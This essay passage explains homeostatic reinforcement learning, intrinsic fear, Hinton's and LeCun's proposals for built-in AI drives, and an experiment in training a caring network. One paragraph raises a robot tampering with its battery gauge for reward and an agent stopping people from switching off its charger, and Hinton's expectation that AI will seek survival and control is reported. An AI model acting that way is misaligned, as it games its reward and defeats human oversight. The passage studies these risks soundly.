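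V-JEPA 2 had learned things that written instructions mostly leave out, such as how a cup moves when a gripper closes around it. But the researchers supplied the goal, as a picture of the result they wanted, and the program searched for movements that would produce it. Given a picture of the cup lying on its side, it would presumably have planned to knock the cup over.

A robot can also learn from the consequences of its own movements, as Sutton thinks a learner must. Later in 2025, the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π\*0.6 partly on robots' attempts at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled how much work the robots did in a given time and roughly halved their failures. But the training rewarded success at the tasks, not the robot's own condition.

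A touch sensor can register damage, but that alone doesn't make a robot avoid it. A pressure sensor in a robot's finger sends the program a number, whether the finger is crushing an egg or being crushed by a hammer. When a hammer hits a person's finger, nerves that respond to damage also trigger a reflex that pulls the hand away, and the person feels pain. A robot will leave its finger under the hammer unless a rule, a reward or something it has read connects the number with moving away.

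*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) notes that most AI systems with bodies can plan and carry out actions but keep no lasting record of their own internal state. It calls the missing part internal embodiment. A battery gauge would give a robot some of this, but the robot would have a drive only if something also made a low reading change what it does. Similarly, the women who inhaled carbon dioxide had both receptors that detected the gas and brains that turned the signal into panic.

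### A reward for staying in balance

Homeostatic reinforcement learning supplies this connection by calculating the reward from the body's needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) set out the theory in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, to explain how animals learn to look after themselves. Each need, such as blood sugar or temperature, has an ideal level called a set point. The animal's drive D measures how far its needs are from their set points:

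D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first need and h₁\* is its set point, and so on for the others. The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

Suppose that n is 4 and m is 2. With only one need, the drive is then the square of the distance from the set point. An animal whose blood sugar is 3 units too low has a drive of 9. A meal that raises its blood sugar by 1 unit reduces the drive to 4, so the reward is 5. If its blood sugar were only 1 unit too low, the same meal would give a reward of 1. At the set point, the meal would give a reward of −1, a punishment for overeating. If the hungry animal is also 3 units short of water, the meal reduces its drive only from about 12.7 to 9.8, so the reward is 2.9 instead of 5. Researchers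 observe the same pattern in animals, which value food more when they are hungry and less when they have another pressing need.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising this reward also keeps an animal's needs as close as possible to their set points, if the animal values immediate rewards more than later ones. Without this preference, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal could nearly starve and recover without losing any reward overall.

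The theory can also explain reactions to harm that hasn't happened yet. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but when experimenters gave animals a signal before each daily injection, the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm themselves at the signal. A simulated agent learned the same response because warming at the signal kept its temperature closer to the set point. Fear conditioning also produces a reaction to a warning signal, but here the programmers supplied only the need to stay near the set point, and the agent learned when to act on it.

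Researchers have started to build such needs into other programs. The simulated creature in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) must manage hunger, thirst and oxygen, and dies if any of them crosses its limit. It has to go under water to drink, so relieving its thirst uses up oxygen. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty for internal imbalance from an agent's ordinary reward, so that success at a task can't make up for serious damage to the agent.

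*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tested such agents with partners. Some agents could observe their partner's internal state, while others had an internal state that changed with their partner's. Only the second kind learned to help. Information about a partner's hunger wasn't enough, just as a battery gauge isn't enough to make a robot recharge.

One objection is that a programmer chooses the set points. If someone changed a robot's ideal battery level from 80 percent to zero, the same program would run the battery down. Animals have set points that keep them alive because natural selection eliminated animals without them. A robot that runs on a real battery has a comparable need, but a simulated creature that dies is usually restarted.

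The reward also depends on measurements, which may be wrong. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, animals use taste to help estimate how well a food will meet their body's needs, so very tasty food can make them overeat. A capable robot might find that tampering with its battery gauge earns as much reward as recharging. Even if the drive works as intended, an agent that needs to keep its battery charged has a reason to stop people from switching off the charger.

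### Programming an agent to be afraid

Ten years ago, Zachary Lipton and colleagues gave game-playing programs a simple mechanism they called intrinsic fear. The revised version of their paper, *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018), describes the problem they wanted to solve: an agent that learns to avoid a catastrophe later forgets the danger and makes the same mistake again. This happens because the agent stops encountering the catastrophe, and new experiences gradually replace the old ones in its training data.

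Lipton and colleagues trained a second network, the fear model, to predict whether a situation would lead to catastrophe within a certain number of moves. They kept the situations that had preceded past catastrophes in a separate store, and half of the fear model's training examples always came from there. The agent then learned to value its moves by this rule:

value of a move = reward + γ × value of the next position − λF

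F is the fear model's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, γ reduces the value of later rewards, and λ sets how strongly F lowers a move's value. Suppose a move earns 1 point and leads to a position worth 10, with γ at 0.9 and λ at 5. The move is worth 10 if F is 0, but only 6 if F is 0.8.

In a simple test environment, agents with the fear model learned to avoid catastrophe permanently, while ordinary agents kept returning to it. The fear model also improved scores in several Atari games, where the researchers counted each lost life as a catastrophe. They proved that an accurate fear model lowers an agent's reward only slightly if the best strategy rarely goes near danger.

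This resembles Byrnes's account of the brain, in which one part learns to predict a built-in alarm. The agent's programmers supply the alarm by deciding what counts as a catastrophe, and the agent learns from experience which situations to avoid. Its fear has some marks of an emotional state but lacks others. The fear comes in degrees and makes a move less attractive, but it ends as soon as the danger does because F depends only on the current position. Developers could subtract a similar term from a language model's reward, but they would first have to decide what counts as a catastrophe for a model that loses nothing when a conversation goes badly.

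### Hinton's mothers and LeCun's guardrails

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts" so that they would protect people instead of themselves (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects AI systems to become more intelligent than people and to want to survive and gain control, so he doubts that people can keep them submissive. The only example he could think of in which a more intelligent being gives way to a less intelligent one was a mother and her baby (Fortune, 2025).

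The comparison shows that intelligence and care can go together, but not how to make a machine care. Mothers' care evolved because it helped their own offspring survive, and even that care is conditional, since some animals abandon or kill their young when food is scarce. A language model can learn from text how mothers behave, but that doesn't mean it would protect people when their safety conflicts with its other goals.

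Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own approach, "objective-driven AI". TechSpot reports that LeCun wants to design systems that can act only to complete objectives people give them, within guardrails. He considers submission to humans and empathy the two most important guardrails. He would add many simple rules, such as not running people over and, in an example from The Decoder, not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He compares these built-in objectives to the instincts and drives of animals.

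LeCun's simple rules are easier to build than empathy. A camera and a program that recognises human shapes may be enough to stop a robot's arm, much as cells in a mouse's retina are enough to start an escape. But submission and empathy depend on concepts such as what a person wants or what would hurt them. The system has to learn these concepts first, so a developer who wanted to hardwire submission or empathy would face the difficulty that Turner described for genes.

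Others object to the relationship between AI and people that Hinton proposes. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, disagreed with him at the time and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the worry that powerful AI systems could spoil people and make them passive. It argues that good caregiving helps others become capable of giving care themselves. Unlike human babies, who eventually grow up, people might stay dependent permanently under Hinton's proposal.

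### An attempt to build a caring network

Balogh (2026) reports in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* that when Hinton was asked in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, he answered "Not really". Balogh tried to build a small version of it, in which the network starts as the child and learns to care from a "mother" network that is later removed.

The child lives in a simulated world where people sometimes ask for water. It can fetch the water or carry on with a task of its own, which Balogh compares to a video game. The child learns from its mother's judgements to rate how acceptable each action is. Suppose someone is thirsty, the water is poisoned and only two steps remain before the deadline. Giving the person the water would poison them, and is rated 0. Continuing with the game would leave too little time to help safely, and is rated 0.2. Replacing the water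 now, which leaves time to serve it on the next step, is rated 1. A veto blocks any action rated below one half, as long as the child has a better one.

Balogh chose a veto because a large enough reward can outweigh an ordinary penalty. If the child loses 10 points for ignoring a thirsty person but earns 15 from the game, it will keep playing. The veto applies no matter how many points the game earns. After the mother had left, the child caused no avoidable harm in 486 trials, including trials with people it had not met during training.

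Balogh also proved that care has to come from outside the child's own reward. If neither the child's reward nor its inputs depend on what happens to other people, then changing which actions hurt them doesn't affect its training, and the child ends up with the same parameters. This resembles the argument about two worlds with the same text.

The child is much simpler than a language model. It receives a ready-made description of each situation, one of only 27, and learning to extract these descriptions from differently worded requests is left to later work. The researcher also defined harm in advance. When compared with a safety filter that looks ahead and blocks harmful actions, the child made the same decisions, so it is unclear whether it cares or only obeys a filter it has learned. Its own reward can still favour the game while someone is thirsty. Hinton hopes for a system that could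 switch off its care but wouldn't want to. Balogh has not shown in general that the child would choose to keep the veto.
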